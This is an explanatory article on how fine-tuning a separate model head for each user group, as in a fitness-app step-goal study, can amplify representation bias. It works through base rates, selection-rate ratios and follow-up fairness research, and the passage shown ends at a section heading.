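# How fine-tuning a shared model for each user group can disadvantage under-represented groups

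## What per-group fine-tuning and representation bias are

Per-group fine-tuning personalises a machine-learning model for different groups of users. Developers first train one shared model on all users' data. They then continue the training separately on each group's data, so that each group (women and men, say, or people with and without diabetes) gets its own version. Representation bias is a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the people it serves. It becomes a concern in per-group fine-tuning when a group has little or lopsided data, because the group's version depends more on that data than the shared model did.

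### A model, its features and its head

A fitness app could use the number of steps a user took in each of the past 48 hours to predict whether tomorrow will be a day of high or low activity, then set a high or low step goal to match. Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023) studied bias with this set-up in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*. "Personal informatics" is researchers' term for apps and wearables that people use to track themselves.

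The 48 step counts are the model's input features, and the outcome, high or low, is the label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit many past examples with known labels. A loss function measures how poorly the predictions fit. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual loss for each example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples has roughly a tenth of the influence on training. Developers hold back some data, the test set, to measure errors on examples the model has never seen.

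A neural network passes its inputs through layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The layers before the last one produce a list of learned features, *z*. The last layer, called the head, turns *z* into a prediction, *p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If *z* has 64 entries, the head has only 65 parameters. Changing *b* alone raises or lowers the predicted probability of a high goal for everyone, while changing *w* alters how much each feature counts.

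Fine-tuning means starting from trained weights and training some or all of them further on new data. Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while the rest train. Tuning only the head is popular because learned features often transfer well. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained a network on 141 million minute-by-minute step counts and then fitted a simple head for each of 21 health conditions. On average, the chance that the model ranked a random person with the condition above a random person without it was 0.732, compared with 0.707 for a simple model using 99 hand-made features, such as daily totals and spells of sitting. Because each head was fitted to a condition rather than a group of users, the result doesn't show whether a head for each group would do as well.

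### Five ways to personalise by group

The simplest method adds the group label to the inputs. One model still trains on everyone's data, but its input has an extra column for each group, with a 1 for members and a 0 for others. In the "aware" model of Yfantidou and colleagues, adding attributes such as gender and diabetes increased the input from 48 numbers to 56. In a simple linear model, the label can only shift a whole group's scores up or down by a fixed amount. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows how this can cause errors. If being young and being female each raise the predicted risk, the model overestimates the risk for young women when their actual risk as a group is low.

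Developers can go further by giving each group its own head. They freeze everything below the head, copy the head once for each group, and fine-tune each copy on that group's examples alone. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a medical-imaging system with a variant in which each demographic subgroup's head starts from random weights instead of a copy. This could matter a good deal for a small group, because its head would have only the group's own examples to learn from, without the benefit of earlier training on everyone's data.

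An adapter is a small set of extra weights, a middle option between fine-tuning only the head and fine-tuning the whole network. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation, for large language models. This method freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W*₀ + *BA*. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while *B* and *A* together have 8,000 at a rank of 4. *B* starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the shared one. Hu and colleagues calculate that storing a hundred adapted versions of the language model GPT-3 takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

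Adapters have made it practical to give each user group its own version of a language model. *CARD* (2026) describes a text generator that sorts users into clusters by their past writing and trains one adapter per cluster. *Personas within Parameters* (2025) takes a similar approach to film ratings, on the grounds that an adapter for each user would need too many parameters. In both, an algorithm forms the groups from users' behaviour, not from what users report about themselves.

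Full fine-tuning updates every weight for each group, so each group ends up with a model as large as the original. A separate, or decoupled, model skips the shared stage and learns only from one group's data. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2023), a survey of emotion-recognition software, gives the example of separate emotion classifiers for women's and men's voices. Its claim that choosing a model by group membership "ensures the model's fairness" is too strong because, as Suriyakumar and colleagues point out, each group's model has to learn from a limited amount of data.

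### Why one model may fit a group badly

The case for personalising rests on a real failure of shared models, to which Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, gave the name aggregation bias. Their framework sorts the ways in which a model can come to harm people by the stage at which the trouble enters. Three sources lie in the data:

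- historical bias, where accurate data record an unjust world;
- representation bias, where the sample under-represents some of the people served;
- measurement bias, where a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what it should measure, or a worse one for some groups.

The other four lie in building and using the model:

- aggregation bias, where one model serves groups for whom the same inputs mean different things;
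- learning bias, where a modelling choice widens gaps in performance;
- evaluation bias, where the test data do not resemble the users;
- deployment bias, where people use the model for something it was not built to do.

Suresh and Guttag's medical example of aggregation bias comes from an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). Levels of HbA1c, the blood marker doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders. A single model that predicts diabetes complications is therefore unlikely to be the best model for any group, even if all groups are equally represented in the data.

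In the step-goal app, suppose that 1,000 extra steps today predict 500 extra tomorrow for most users, but 500 fewer for users with a joint problem, who need to rest. Suppose also that users with a joint problem supply a tenth of the data and that activity varies equally in both groups. The straight line that best fits everyone then predicts 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × (−500) = 400 extra steps tomorrow for every 1,000 extra today. That is slightly too low for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. A flexible network can avoid some of this error, because step patterns partly reveal a person's gender, age and weight, and the network can treat different patterns differently. A more flexible shared model therefore presumably leaves less for personalisation to correct.

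Per-group fine-tuning can correct aggregation bias, but it can also cause learning bias, depending largely on each group's data. As an example of learning bias, Suresh and Guttag cite work in which shrinking a model to save space reduced accuracy most on under-represented kinds of data, because a model with limited capacity retains the most frequent patterns. Yfantidou and colleagues classify per-group fine-tuning as a source of learning bias, having reported that it amplified the imbalances in their fitness data.

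### Three forms of representation bias

A group's share of the data can differ from its share of the population, the group can have too little data, or its data can sample some outcomes more heavily than others. The invented counts below show each problem separately. All three examples assume that half of each person's days are actually high-activity days, in both groups.

| Fault | Minority's share of the people served | Minority examples (of which high activity) | Majority examples (of which high activity) |
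|---|---|---|---|
| Out of proportion | 50% | 2,000 (1,000) | 8,000 (4,000) |
| Too few | 2% | 20 (10) | 980 (490) |
| Uneven outcomes | 40% | 4,000 (1,200) | 6,000 (3,000) |

"Minority" here means the group with fewer examples in the training data, whatever its share of the population. In Yfantidou and colleagues' data, for example, people of healthy weight are a minority.

In the first row, the minority makes up half of the users but contributes only a fifth of the data, so the shared model is fitted mostly to the majority's data. Per-group tuning partly corrects this because it trains each group's head only on that group's data. However, the frozen features beneath the head still come from the unbalanced data.

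The sampling in the second row is perfect, but 20 examples are very few to learn from. Suresh and Guttag give the example of pregnant women in a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40. Pregnant women make up about 5% of that population, so the model will probably be less reliable for them even if the sampling is perfect. A group's small number of examples matters more when a model is fine-tuned on that group alone.

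In the third row, the group has plenty of data, but its inactive days are over-sampled, perhaps because many of its members joined through a clinic. A head tuned on these examples learns that only 30% of the group's days are active. This fault is the easiest to overlook because a headcount by group does not reveal it. It is also hard to distinguish from a real difference between groups. If the group really is less active, the sample is accurate, and any injustice behind the figure counts as historical bias.

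None of these faults guarantees harm. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of fixed size while varying one subgroup's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. The researchers argue that a group's share matters when the pre-trained network represents the group's examples differently from everyone else's. In their account, when the representations overlap, the model can learn what it needs for the minority from the majority's data. They prove a version of this for fine-tuning only the last layer, and call their evidence for a causal link preliminary.

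### Three meanings of "worse served"

A claim that fine-tuning left a group worse served can mean three things, and a group may do well in one sense and badly in another.

**Fewer favourable predictions.** A group's base rate is the share of its recorded examples that have the positive outcome. In the table's last row, this is 1,200 / 4,000 = 30% for the minority and 3,000 / 6,000 = 50% for the majority. A group's selection rate is the share of its examples that get a positive prediction from the model. If the app sets high goals for 800 of the 4,000 minority examples, the minority's selection rate is 800 / 4,000 = 20%. The disparate impact ratio is the minority's rate divided by the majority's. For base rates, it is 30 / 50 = 0.6. If the majority's selection rate is 50%, the ratio for selection rates is 20 / 50 = 0.4, so the model has widened a difference that was already in the data. By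 a common rule of thumb, ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 are acceptable.

The ratio does not measure whether the predictions are right. Yfantidou and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes both groups are equally able to be active. The rival view is that the data show what each group can do, in which case a ratio below 1 may be accurate. A high goal may also be poor advice for some people, such as someone with a bad knee.

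**Higher error than under the shared model.** The gain from personalisation is a group's error under the shared model minus its error under the personalised one, so a negative gain means harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues computed it for a screening test for sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, after adding sex and age group to the inputs. Error over all 1,152 patients fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the gain was 19.3 − 21.9 = −2.6 percentage points for women over 60 and 23.9 − 26.7 = −2.8 for men under 30. The latter is the worst-group gain, the smallest among the six groups. The average over all patients does not show either loss. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) notes that studies of personalisation often fail to report meaningful measures of it.

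Fine-tuning can help every group and still widen the gap between them. Suppose it cuts the minority's error from 30% to 28% and the majority's from 20% to 12%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 16. The minority's 2-point gain matters when deciding whether it should accept the tuned model, while the 16-point gap is relevant to whether the app treats its users equally.

A group can also have a positive gain but a low selection rate. Suppose the shared model is wrong about 35% of the minority in the table's last row, and the tuned model gives all of them a low goal. On these data, the tuned model's error is 30%, because it is wrong only about the active days. The group's gain is 35 − 30 = +5 points, and its selection rate is zero.

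## The fitness-tracker study that reported the effect

The claim that per-group fine-tuning amplifies imbalances in the data comes from one experiment on one dataset. Yfantidou and colleagues published the experiment in 2023 as part of a wider audit of bias in fitness apps. In its most striking result, the tuned model gave people with diabetes only low step goals, even if they were active.

### The users and the prediction task

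The step counts came from MyHeart Counts, a Stanford University heart-health study run through an iPhone app. It had step data for 4,920 users, roughly one in six of whom were women. Compared with the general population, the dataset also under-represented young people, people who were not white, people with high blood pressure and people outside the healthy weight range, although this last group still outnumbered people of healthy weight.

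Yfantidou and colleagues divided the users into two groups by each of eight attributes: gender, age, race, body-mass index (BMI), diabetes, high blood pressure, joint problems, and whether the user had a health condition. Several of the disadvantaged groups also differed from their counterparts in recorded activity. The researchers warn that these differences may not be real. Women in the dataset, for example, tended to own older devices and used more third-party fitness apps, whose accuracy is unknown.

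The task was the step-goal prediction described earlier. The article's text doesn't give the cut-off between high and low activity, which affects each group's base rate. If "high" meant above the user's own median, about half of each user's days would be high, so every group would have a base rate near 50%. With a single cut-off for all users, a group that walks less would have a lower base rate. Base rates did differ between groups in this dataset, so the cut-off was probably closer to a single one for all users.

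The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of the items so far. The researchers trained two shared versions, an "aware" model whose input included the user's attributes and an "unaware" model whose input was only the step counts.

### From one shared head to one per group

To personalise the model, the researchers borrowed the design of CultureNet, a system that estimates autistic children's engagement from images of their faces. They trained the network on all users, then froze everything below the head and tuned a separate copy of the head for each group, using cross-entropy, the −log *p* loss described earlier.

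Each head starts with the shared values of *w* and *b*, but nothing in the method as described keeps it near them. The result therefore depends on how much data the group has and how long training lasts.

Suppose women and men contribute the same number of days per person. Men then supply five-sixths of the examples used to learn the frozen features. If those features do not separate women's active days from their inactive ones, a new head can do little to correct this.

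There are two groups for each of eight attributes, so there are sixteen heads, and every user belongs to eight of the groups. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes could get her goal from the head for women, the head for people with diabetes or the head for her age group, and these goals might differ. The experiment compared groups one attribute at a time, so it did not require choosing which head a real app should use.

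### Worse ratios and no clear gain in accuracy

Tuning did not significantly improve performance for either the privileged or the unprivileged groups. This is surprising because personalisation had greatly improved predictions of pain, stress and engagement in earlier studies, which were part of why Yfantidou and colleagues tried it. The shared LSTM may already have been inferring much of what it needed about a user's group from the step counts, which would leave little for a separate head to add.

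The disparate impact ratio, meanwhile, got worse. On every attribute, with race a borderline exception, the personalised models were more biased than the aware model, the unaware model or both. Because this wording doesn't specify which, a developer who already runs an unaware model can't tell from it whether tuning would make that model more biased. In their discussion, the researchers say more strongly that personalised models did worse on bias across all attributes, but the earlier, more careful wording is more reliable.

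Even before fine-tuning, the shared models reproduced the imbalances in the data and sometimes enlarged them. The gap between people with and without diabetes was already the largest of the eight. After tuning, the selection rate for people with diabetes was zero, so the disparate impact ratio, which divides their rate by the majority's, was also zero. The researchers call this "maximum bias" because zero is the lowest value the ratio can take.

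This result is troubling even if the two groups need not get high goals at equal rates. A head that always predicts low activity misses all of the group's active days and makes no use of the 48 step counts. A person with diabetes who walks for two hours a day gets the same goal as one who barely leaves the house. The step meant to personalise the app therefore removed any distinctions the shared model had drawn among people with diabetes. The group's overall error might still have fallen, if most of its days were inactive.

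### What the ratio leaves open

The evidence of harm is weaker for the other seven attributes because it consists of selection rates. The text doesn't report each group's error, so readers cannot calculate how much any group gained from personalisation. The lack of a significant improvement doesn't show whether a group was harmed either. Suppose a minority group has 50 test days and the model is wrong on 30% of them. The 95% margin of error is then about 13 percentage points, so a real 5-point loss in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

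A ratio can also worsen when nobody in the minority loses a high goal. If the shared model gives high goals to 36% of the minority and 45% of the majority, the ratio is 0.8. If tuning leaves the minority's rate unchanged and raises the majority's to 60%, the ratio falls to 0.6. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the extra high goals suit the people who get them. In the diabetes case, the minority's own rate fell sharply, but the text doesn't describe the other groups in the same way.

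Yfantidou and colleagues chose this measure because, they argue, comparisons of error rates can hide differences in who gets the favourable prediction. That is true, but selection rates can also hide differences in error, so a developer would need both to decide whether to keep the tuned heads.

The researchers also looked at people who belong to two groups at once, though only with the unaware shared model. Among people with diabetes, the gaps were wider for those in a second minority on almost every attribute, and widest for those who also had heart disease or were over 65. The researchers did not tune heads for these combinations. Doing so would have meant training on even fewer examples.

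### Whether fine-tuning was the cause

To explain the effect, Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that personalised models "amplify data representation biases through fine-tuning". They offer this as an intuition about the training process and ran no experiment to isolate it. The data included few people with diabetes, and they were less active than other users. Either fact, or both together, could have produced a head that always predicts low activity.

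These explanations would not be hard to separate. The researchers could have cut the group without diabetes down to the size of the diabetes group and tuned a head on what remained. If that head also became erratic, small numbers would be the likely cause. They could also have resampled the diabetes group's examples so that half were active days, then tuned again. If the head still gave only low goals, that would be evidence against the base rate as the cause, and perhaps for frozen features that don't suit the group. Unfreezing some of the lower layers would test that last possibility.

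Other results in the same article suggest that unequal outcomes in the data do not fully explain the models' bias. The data for people with high blood pressure looked unbiased, but the models trained on it were biased. Of all eight attributes, high blood pressure had the largest difference between the bias in the data and the bias in the model. Training on everyone's data had created a disparity that was absent from the base rates, so the shared model is not a neutral baseline for judging what tuning added.

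To see how far their findings generalise, Yfantidou and colleagues repeated part of the audit on two more datasets. LifeSnaps holds more than four months of data from 71 people, and the researchers used it for the same step-goal task. MIMIC-III covers more than 38,000 patients in the intensive care units of a US hospital, and the researchers used it to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Young people were over-represented in LifeSnaps because it recruited at universities, and old people were over-represented in MIMIC-III, as one would expect in intensive care. Outcomes did not differ much between groups in either dataset.

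The models showed no statistically significant bias in LifeSnaps, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. In MIMIC-III, the models amplified bias for patients who were female, elderly, uninsured or not English-speaking, even though the outcomes were evenly sampled. The ratio means something different here because the "positive" prediction is death, so a higher rate of positive predictions does not favour a group.

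For both datasets, the researchers report results only from baseline models and describe no heads tuned for each group. MIMIC-III therefore supports their broader point that models can amplify bias, but the evidence that per-group tuning makes it worse comes only from MyHeart Counts. In that experiment, they used one network and tuned only its last layer. They also acknowledge that the users were all in the US, that the data record gender as binary, and that some relevant attributes, such as disability and pregnancy, are missing.

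### The "ideal" test set that hid the gap

The ratio depended heavily on the choice of test data. Yfantidou and colleagues tested their models on a random sample of the data, which they call "realistic". They then drew an "ideal" subset from it in which both groups had the same base rate, so that the ratio in the data was exactly 1. The models consistently looked less biased on the ideal set. They conclude that a benchmark built to resemble a fair world can hide a model's faults.

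Some simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose a model gives high goals on 80% of active days and 20% of inactive days, in both groups. If 30% of the minority's days and 50% of the majority's are active, the selection rates are:

- minority: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%
- majority: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

The ratio is 0.76, just outside the usual limits. On an ideal test set, where half of each group's days are active, both selection rates are 50% and the ratio is 1. The model is the same in both cases and responds to an active day in the same way for both groups.

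The ideal set did hide something, but it may have been a difference between the groups' days rather than a fault in the model. Treating either test set as the correct one would be misleading.

Running the test on both sets is more useful. A gap that remains when the base rates are equal must come from the model's errors, since the model then gives similar days different predictions depending on the group. The diabetes head would fail on either set, because a selection rate of zero gives a ratio of zero however the test days are chosen.

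### Follow-up work to 2026

Yfantidou and colleagues called for "bias-aware" personalisation but did not build a method for it. Their guidelines recommend rebalancing the data, reporting fairness measures alongside accuracy, checking combinations of attributes and retesting a model after release. As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a repeat of the per-group experiment. Fairness checks of any kind are rare in this field. *(Un)fair devices* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), a review since extended to cover 2018 to 2025, surveyed a leading journal on wearable and mobile computing and found that the share of papers reporting such checks never exceeded 10%.

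The closest follow-up, *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024), has the same first author. In it, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues studied how the choice of layers to fine-tune affects different groups. They first trained a network on unlabelled recordings to match two altered copies of the same recording. They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples, starting with every layer below the head frozen and gradually unfreezing them. For comparison, they trained a similar network on the labels from the start.

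This study used a broader set of measures than the 2023 one. Besides the disparate impact ratio, the researchers compared groups on four error ratios, including one for missed positives, and recorded how far each ratio was from 1. On MIMIC-III, the average distance was 0.24 for the network trained on labels from the start and 0.21 for the best fine-tuned one. On GLOBEM, a dataset for detecting depression from phone and activity records, the averages were 0.23 and 0.17. A third dataset, on sleep, showed no significant difference.

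On the first two datasets, results were most even when an intermediate amount of the network was unfrozen. Tuning only the head, as in the MyHeart Counts experiment, did worse on these measures than freezing only the middle layer. The 2023 result may therefore be partly due to tuning only the head. The 2024 study can't confirm this, because it tuned each network on all users together and never gave a group its own version.

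The GLOBEM result also deserves little weight, because making predictions more even across groups isn't much use when they are barely better than chance. The best fine-tuned network ranked a random person with depression above a random person without it only 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The MIMIC-III figures are more informative, particularly about splitting users into two groups. For the network trained on labels from the start, the equivalent ranking score was 0.839 for white patients, 0.762 for Black patients and 0.955 for Hispanic patients. A single "non-white" group, like the one in the MyHeart Counts experiment, would have combined the patients with the lowest score and those with the highest. Across the datasets, groups that made up more than 35% of users had scores close to the overall figure, while smaller groups' scores were often far from it. Some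 of that variation is probably noise, since a score based on few people is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Black patients, for example, ran from 0.65 to 0.85.

A separate team, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), examined fine-tuning for heart-rate prediction in *FairTune*. They started with a model trained on more than 200 million segments of pulse recordings, mostly from intensive care. They fine-tuned it on one of three datasets, recorded by wrist sensors, smartphones or hospital monitors, and tested it on another. Average error fell by 74 to 80%, for instance from 89.5 to 17.6 beats per minute on the wrist-sensor data.

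The tuned models could still be much less accurate for one sex than the other. When the researchers tuned the model on smartphone recordings and tested it on wrist sensors, its error was 21.4 beats per minute for men and 14.4 for women. The gap may exist because men's heart rates varied more in the wrist-sensor data, which makes them harder to predict. A shortage of data from men is a much less likely explanation, because men supplied 49% of the smartphone data.

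Panchumarthi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can widen gaps between groups, but their experiment cannot show what per-group tuning would do, because they tuned one model per dataset for women and men together. They also had no useful shared model to compare it with. The original model's average error was 90 beats per minute, about as large as a heart rate itself, so it was not really predicting heart rate.

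They also tried three ways of making the tuning fairer: giving more weight to the under-represented gender, giving more weight to whichever gender had the higher error, and penalising the network for features that reveal gender. Across six pairings of datasets, these methods reduced the gap in only 7 of 18 cases, though the researchers describe the reductions as consistent. In one of those seven, giving more weight to the gender with the higher error cut the gap from 4.9 to 2.0 beats per minute by making predictions much worse for both women and men. The average error nearly doubled, from 18.7 to 37.0.

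## Checking outcome rates: how a group's average decides for its members

A low base rate alone could have led the diabetes head to set only low goals. This can happen even if a group has millions of accurately recorded examples. Training pulls the head's average prediction to the group's base rate, and a yes-or-no cut-off can then turn a low average into a low goal for every member.

### Why a tuned head matches the base rate

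An example's score is *w*·*z* + *b*, *p* is the predicted probability of an active day, and *y* is 1 if the day was active and 0 if it was inactive. As the score increases, the example's cross-entropy loss changes at the rate *p* − *y*. If the head predicted 0.7, the rate is +0.7 for an inactive day, so a lower score would reduce the loss, and −0.3 for an active day, so a higher score would reduce it.

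The intercept *b* adds the same amount to every score. The average loss therefore changes with *b* at a rate equal to the average of *p* − *y* over the group's examples. At the best value of *b*, this rate is zero:

(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*) = 0, so the average of *p* equals the average of *y*.

The average of *y* is the group's base rate. If 25% of a group's recorded days are active, a fully trained head predicts 25% on average. This holds regardless of how many examples the group has or whether the records are correct.

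Actuaries call this the balance property, because it makes total predicted claims equal total actual claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, stresses that the result depends only on the fitting procedure, not on the process that generated the data. The property requires an intercept and a loss matched to the function that produces the prediction, as cross-entropy is matched to σ. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) describes how actuaries apply it to neural networks by keeping the features from the last hidden layer and refitting the output layer so that the totals match. Tuning a head for one group likewise makes the predicted and actual totals match for that group.

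The group's average prediction matches its base rate exactly only on the training examples, and only once training has converged. If developers stop early, the average will probably lie between the shared model's average prediction for the group and the base rate.

Adding the group label to the inputs can have the same effect. As Wüthrich notes, the property holds separately for each level of a categorical input, so a single head that receives the label directly will also match each group's base rate.

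The same tendency appears in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without pooling their data. *FedReMa* (2024) uses the gradient of cross-entropy to explain why a client's model gives higher predicted values to the outcomes that dominate its own data. *FedBABU* (2021) cites earlier findings that the head is easily biased because it is the layer closest to the client's outcomes.

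### How every member can lose a high goal

Suppose majority users are active on 50% of days and minority users on only 25%, and the minority makes up a tenth of all users. The app's only useful signal is strong recent activity, which precedes two-thirds of active days and one-third of inactive days in both groups. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so the signal doubles the odds of an active day and its absence halves them.

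The shared model learns from a pooled base rate of 47.5%, or odds of about 0.9. It gives people with the signal a probability of 64% and people without it 31%. At a cut-off of 50%, everyone with the signal gets a high goal. This group includes half of the majority and 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 41.7% of the minority, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.83. The model is correct on about two-thirds of days in each group, but its average prediction for the minority is 45%, far above the minority's actual rate of 25%.

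A head tuned on the minority corrects that average. The group's base rate of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The signal raises the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4, and its absence lowers them to 1 to 6, a probability of 0.14. The average prediction is now 25%, as the derivation requires, but no member of the group gets a high goal because none reaches 0.5.

| Model for the minority | Minority members given high goals | Disparate impact ratio | Active members given high goals | Accuracy |
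|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, cut-off 0.5 | 41.7% | 0.83 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Own head, cut-off 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 75.0% |
| Own head, cut-off 0.3 | 41.7% | 0.83 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The minority's accuracy rises because three-quarters of its days are inactive. Its average loss also falls, from 0.62 to 0.52, and accuracy across all users rises from 66.7% to 67.5%. A developer who checked only these figures would keep the tuned head, although it now misses every active member of the minority.

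Standard checks of the probabilities would not catch the problem either. A basic one, described in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), divides the number of people who had the outcome by the number the model expected. For the minority, the shared model scores 25/45 = 0.56, a large overestimate, while the tuned head scores a perfect 1. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) describe an extreme case they call "pathological", in which a model passes such checks by predicting the group's average for every member, without distinguishing between them.

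The tuned head in the example is better than that, because it still ranks people with the signal above people without it, but applying the cut-off removes this distinction. In a group with base rate π, a person passes a cut-off of 0.5 only if some pattern in their data multiplies the odds by more than (1 − π)/π, which is 1.5 for a base rate of 40%, 3 for 25% and 9 for 10%.

The same thing may have happened to people with diabetes in the MyHeart Counts experiment, but nobody has established that it did. The group's low recorded activity fits this explanation, but its plausibility depends on how low the activity was. If 40% of the group's days were active, the base rate could explain the result only if two days of step counts never raised anyone's odds of an active day by more than half, which seems unlikely. If only 10% were active, the explanation would be much more plausible.

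If the tuned head's probabilities all fell below 0.5 but were still higher for active people than for inactive ones, the base rate would be the likely cause. If they also failed to rank active people higher, too little data or unsuitable frozen features would be more likely.

A more recent study found a similar effect in image recognition. In *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning*, Hou, Shang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on data in which some classes of image were common and others rare. Accuracy rose on the common classes and fell on the rare ones, and when the data were severely unbalanced, the tuned model's accuracy was more uneven across classes than the original's. A standard correction for unequal class shares did not fully restore the balance, so the damage probably went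 beyond a shifted intercept. The experiment compared classes of image rather than groups of users, so it supports only the general point that fine-tuning can amplify unequal outcomes.

### Why deleting the group label does not help

Going back to one shared model and removing the group label from its inputs doesn't solve this problem if other inputs reveal the group. Yfantidou and colleagues attribute the bias in their "unaware" model to such proxies.

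In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) measured how much step counts reveal about a person. For a week, about 1,000 residents of a German city wore a thigh sensor that recorded their step count every 15 seconds. From these counts alone, the best models rated a random person aged 55 or over as more likely to be in that age group than a random younger person 78% of the time, and did equally well at telling women from men. They were much worse at predicting education (65%), and even that result may have come from education's correlation with age.

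Richer data reveal more about users. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from 162,000 people, using 27 measures from Apple devices, including heart rate, walking speed and body mass. The model's summaries of users' weeks distinguished the sexes almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 99.9%, and predicted age to within 3.7 years on average. Simple weekly averages and standard deviations scored 93.1% for sex. The sex and age figures are somewhat inflated because the software that produces some of the measures uses the wearer's age and sex. The score for diabetes was 76.5%, so a model could infer that label only roughly.

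The 48 hourly counts in the MyHeart Counts experiment are much coarser than either dataset, and presumably reveal less. But a model can treat people differently without being certain of their group. In the worked example, suppose the inputs also include a feature, such as walking rhythm, that differs between the groups but is otherwise unrelated to activity. If someone has a probability *q* of belonging to the minority based on this feature, their expected base rate is 0.5 − 0.25*q*. Once *q* exceeds two-thirds, that rate is below one-third, and the signal can no longer raise the person's probability to 0.5. A well-trained model with no group label would then deny a high goal to anyone who looked more than two-thirds likely to be in the minority, including majority members with a similar walking rhythm.

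Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this point. As a model's loss approaches the lowest achievable using both the inputs and the group label, its predictions come to match the actual rates within each group. This holds even for a model that never receives the label, if the inputs contain enough of the same information. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If one group makes up a tenth of users and another the remaining nine-tenths, it allows a mismatch three times as large for the smaller group. In tests on census incomes and on criminal defendants in Florida, ordinary training produced scores fairly close to the actual rates for many groups, including when the model did not use the group attribute.

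Removing all group information would be more thorough, but it can make the prediction useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports a proof that when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome leaves no predictive signal.

### Two views of a recorded difference

Some researchers want a personalised head's predictions to reflect its group's outcome rates. *No Fear of Classifier Biases* (2023) argues that the head should favour outcomes that are more common in the client's own data, because this prior knowledge makes its predictions more likely to be right. That is sensible for an app that sorts photos, but for step goals it depends on what the recorded difference between groups means.

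Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named the two opposing positions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. The positions differ on how well the data, such as steps counted by a phone, reflect what a decision-maker wants to know, such as a person's ability to be active. "What you see is what you get" is the view that the data reflect this ability accurately. "We're all equal" is the view that groups have the same ability, so any recorded difference has another cause, such as older devices that miss steps.

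"We're all equal" can also mean that groups may really differ, but decision-makers should treat them as equal because the causes of the differences are outside people's control. This reading suits physical activity. Yfantidou and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's finding that women, older adults and people with chronic diseases, among others, often have less access to safe and affordable places to be active. Lower step counts in these groups could be accurate and still be a poor reason to expect less of their members.

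Each position leads to different measures. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, derive them from the single principle that the difference between two groups' selection rates should be no larger than the real difference between the groups. If the groups are equal, their selection rates must be equal too, which the disparate impact ratio checks. If the records are accurate, it is enough for the groups to have equal true positive rates (the share of active people given high goals) and equal false positive rates (the share of inactive people given them).

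In the worked example, the shared model meets the second standard exactly, with a true positive rate of two-thirds and a false positive rate of one-third in both groups. It does not meet the first, although its ratio of 0.83 is within the usual limits. The tuned heads fail both standards. They give high goals to 50% of the majority and none of the minority, twice the recorded difference of 25 percentage points. A developer can therefore reject the tuned heads without deciding which standard is right.

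For less extreme models, the choice matters, and either mistake has a downside. Yeom and Tschantz show that if the 25-point difference is real, any model with equal selection rates can be at most 1 − 0.25/2 = 87.5% accurate, averaged over the two groups, however good its inputs. If the difference is not real, a model can have equal error rates on the recorded data and still disadvantage the minority. They consider it unrealistic that all or none of the recorded difference is real, and propose estimating the fraction that is. If that fraction were a third, selection rates in the example could differ by up to 8.3 points, which equals the shared model's gap. However, nobody can determine this fraction from the data.

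A third kind of measure tests whether a prediction means the same thing in each group. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) links it to the "what you see is what you get" view, because it allows groups' outcomes to differ as far as their base rates do. This kind of measure offers little protection here. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy one common version, in which a high goal is equally likely to be correct in each group, while giving high goals to nearly all of one group and almost none of the other.

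### When the prediction sets a goal

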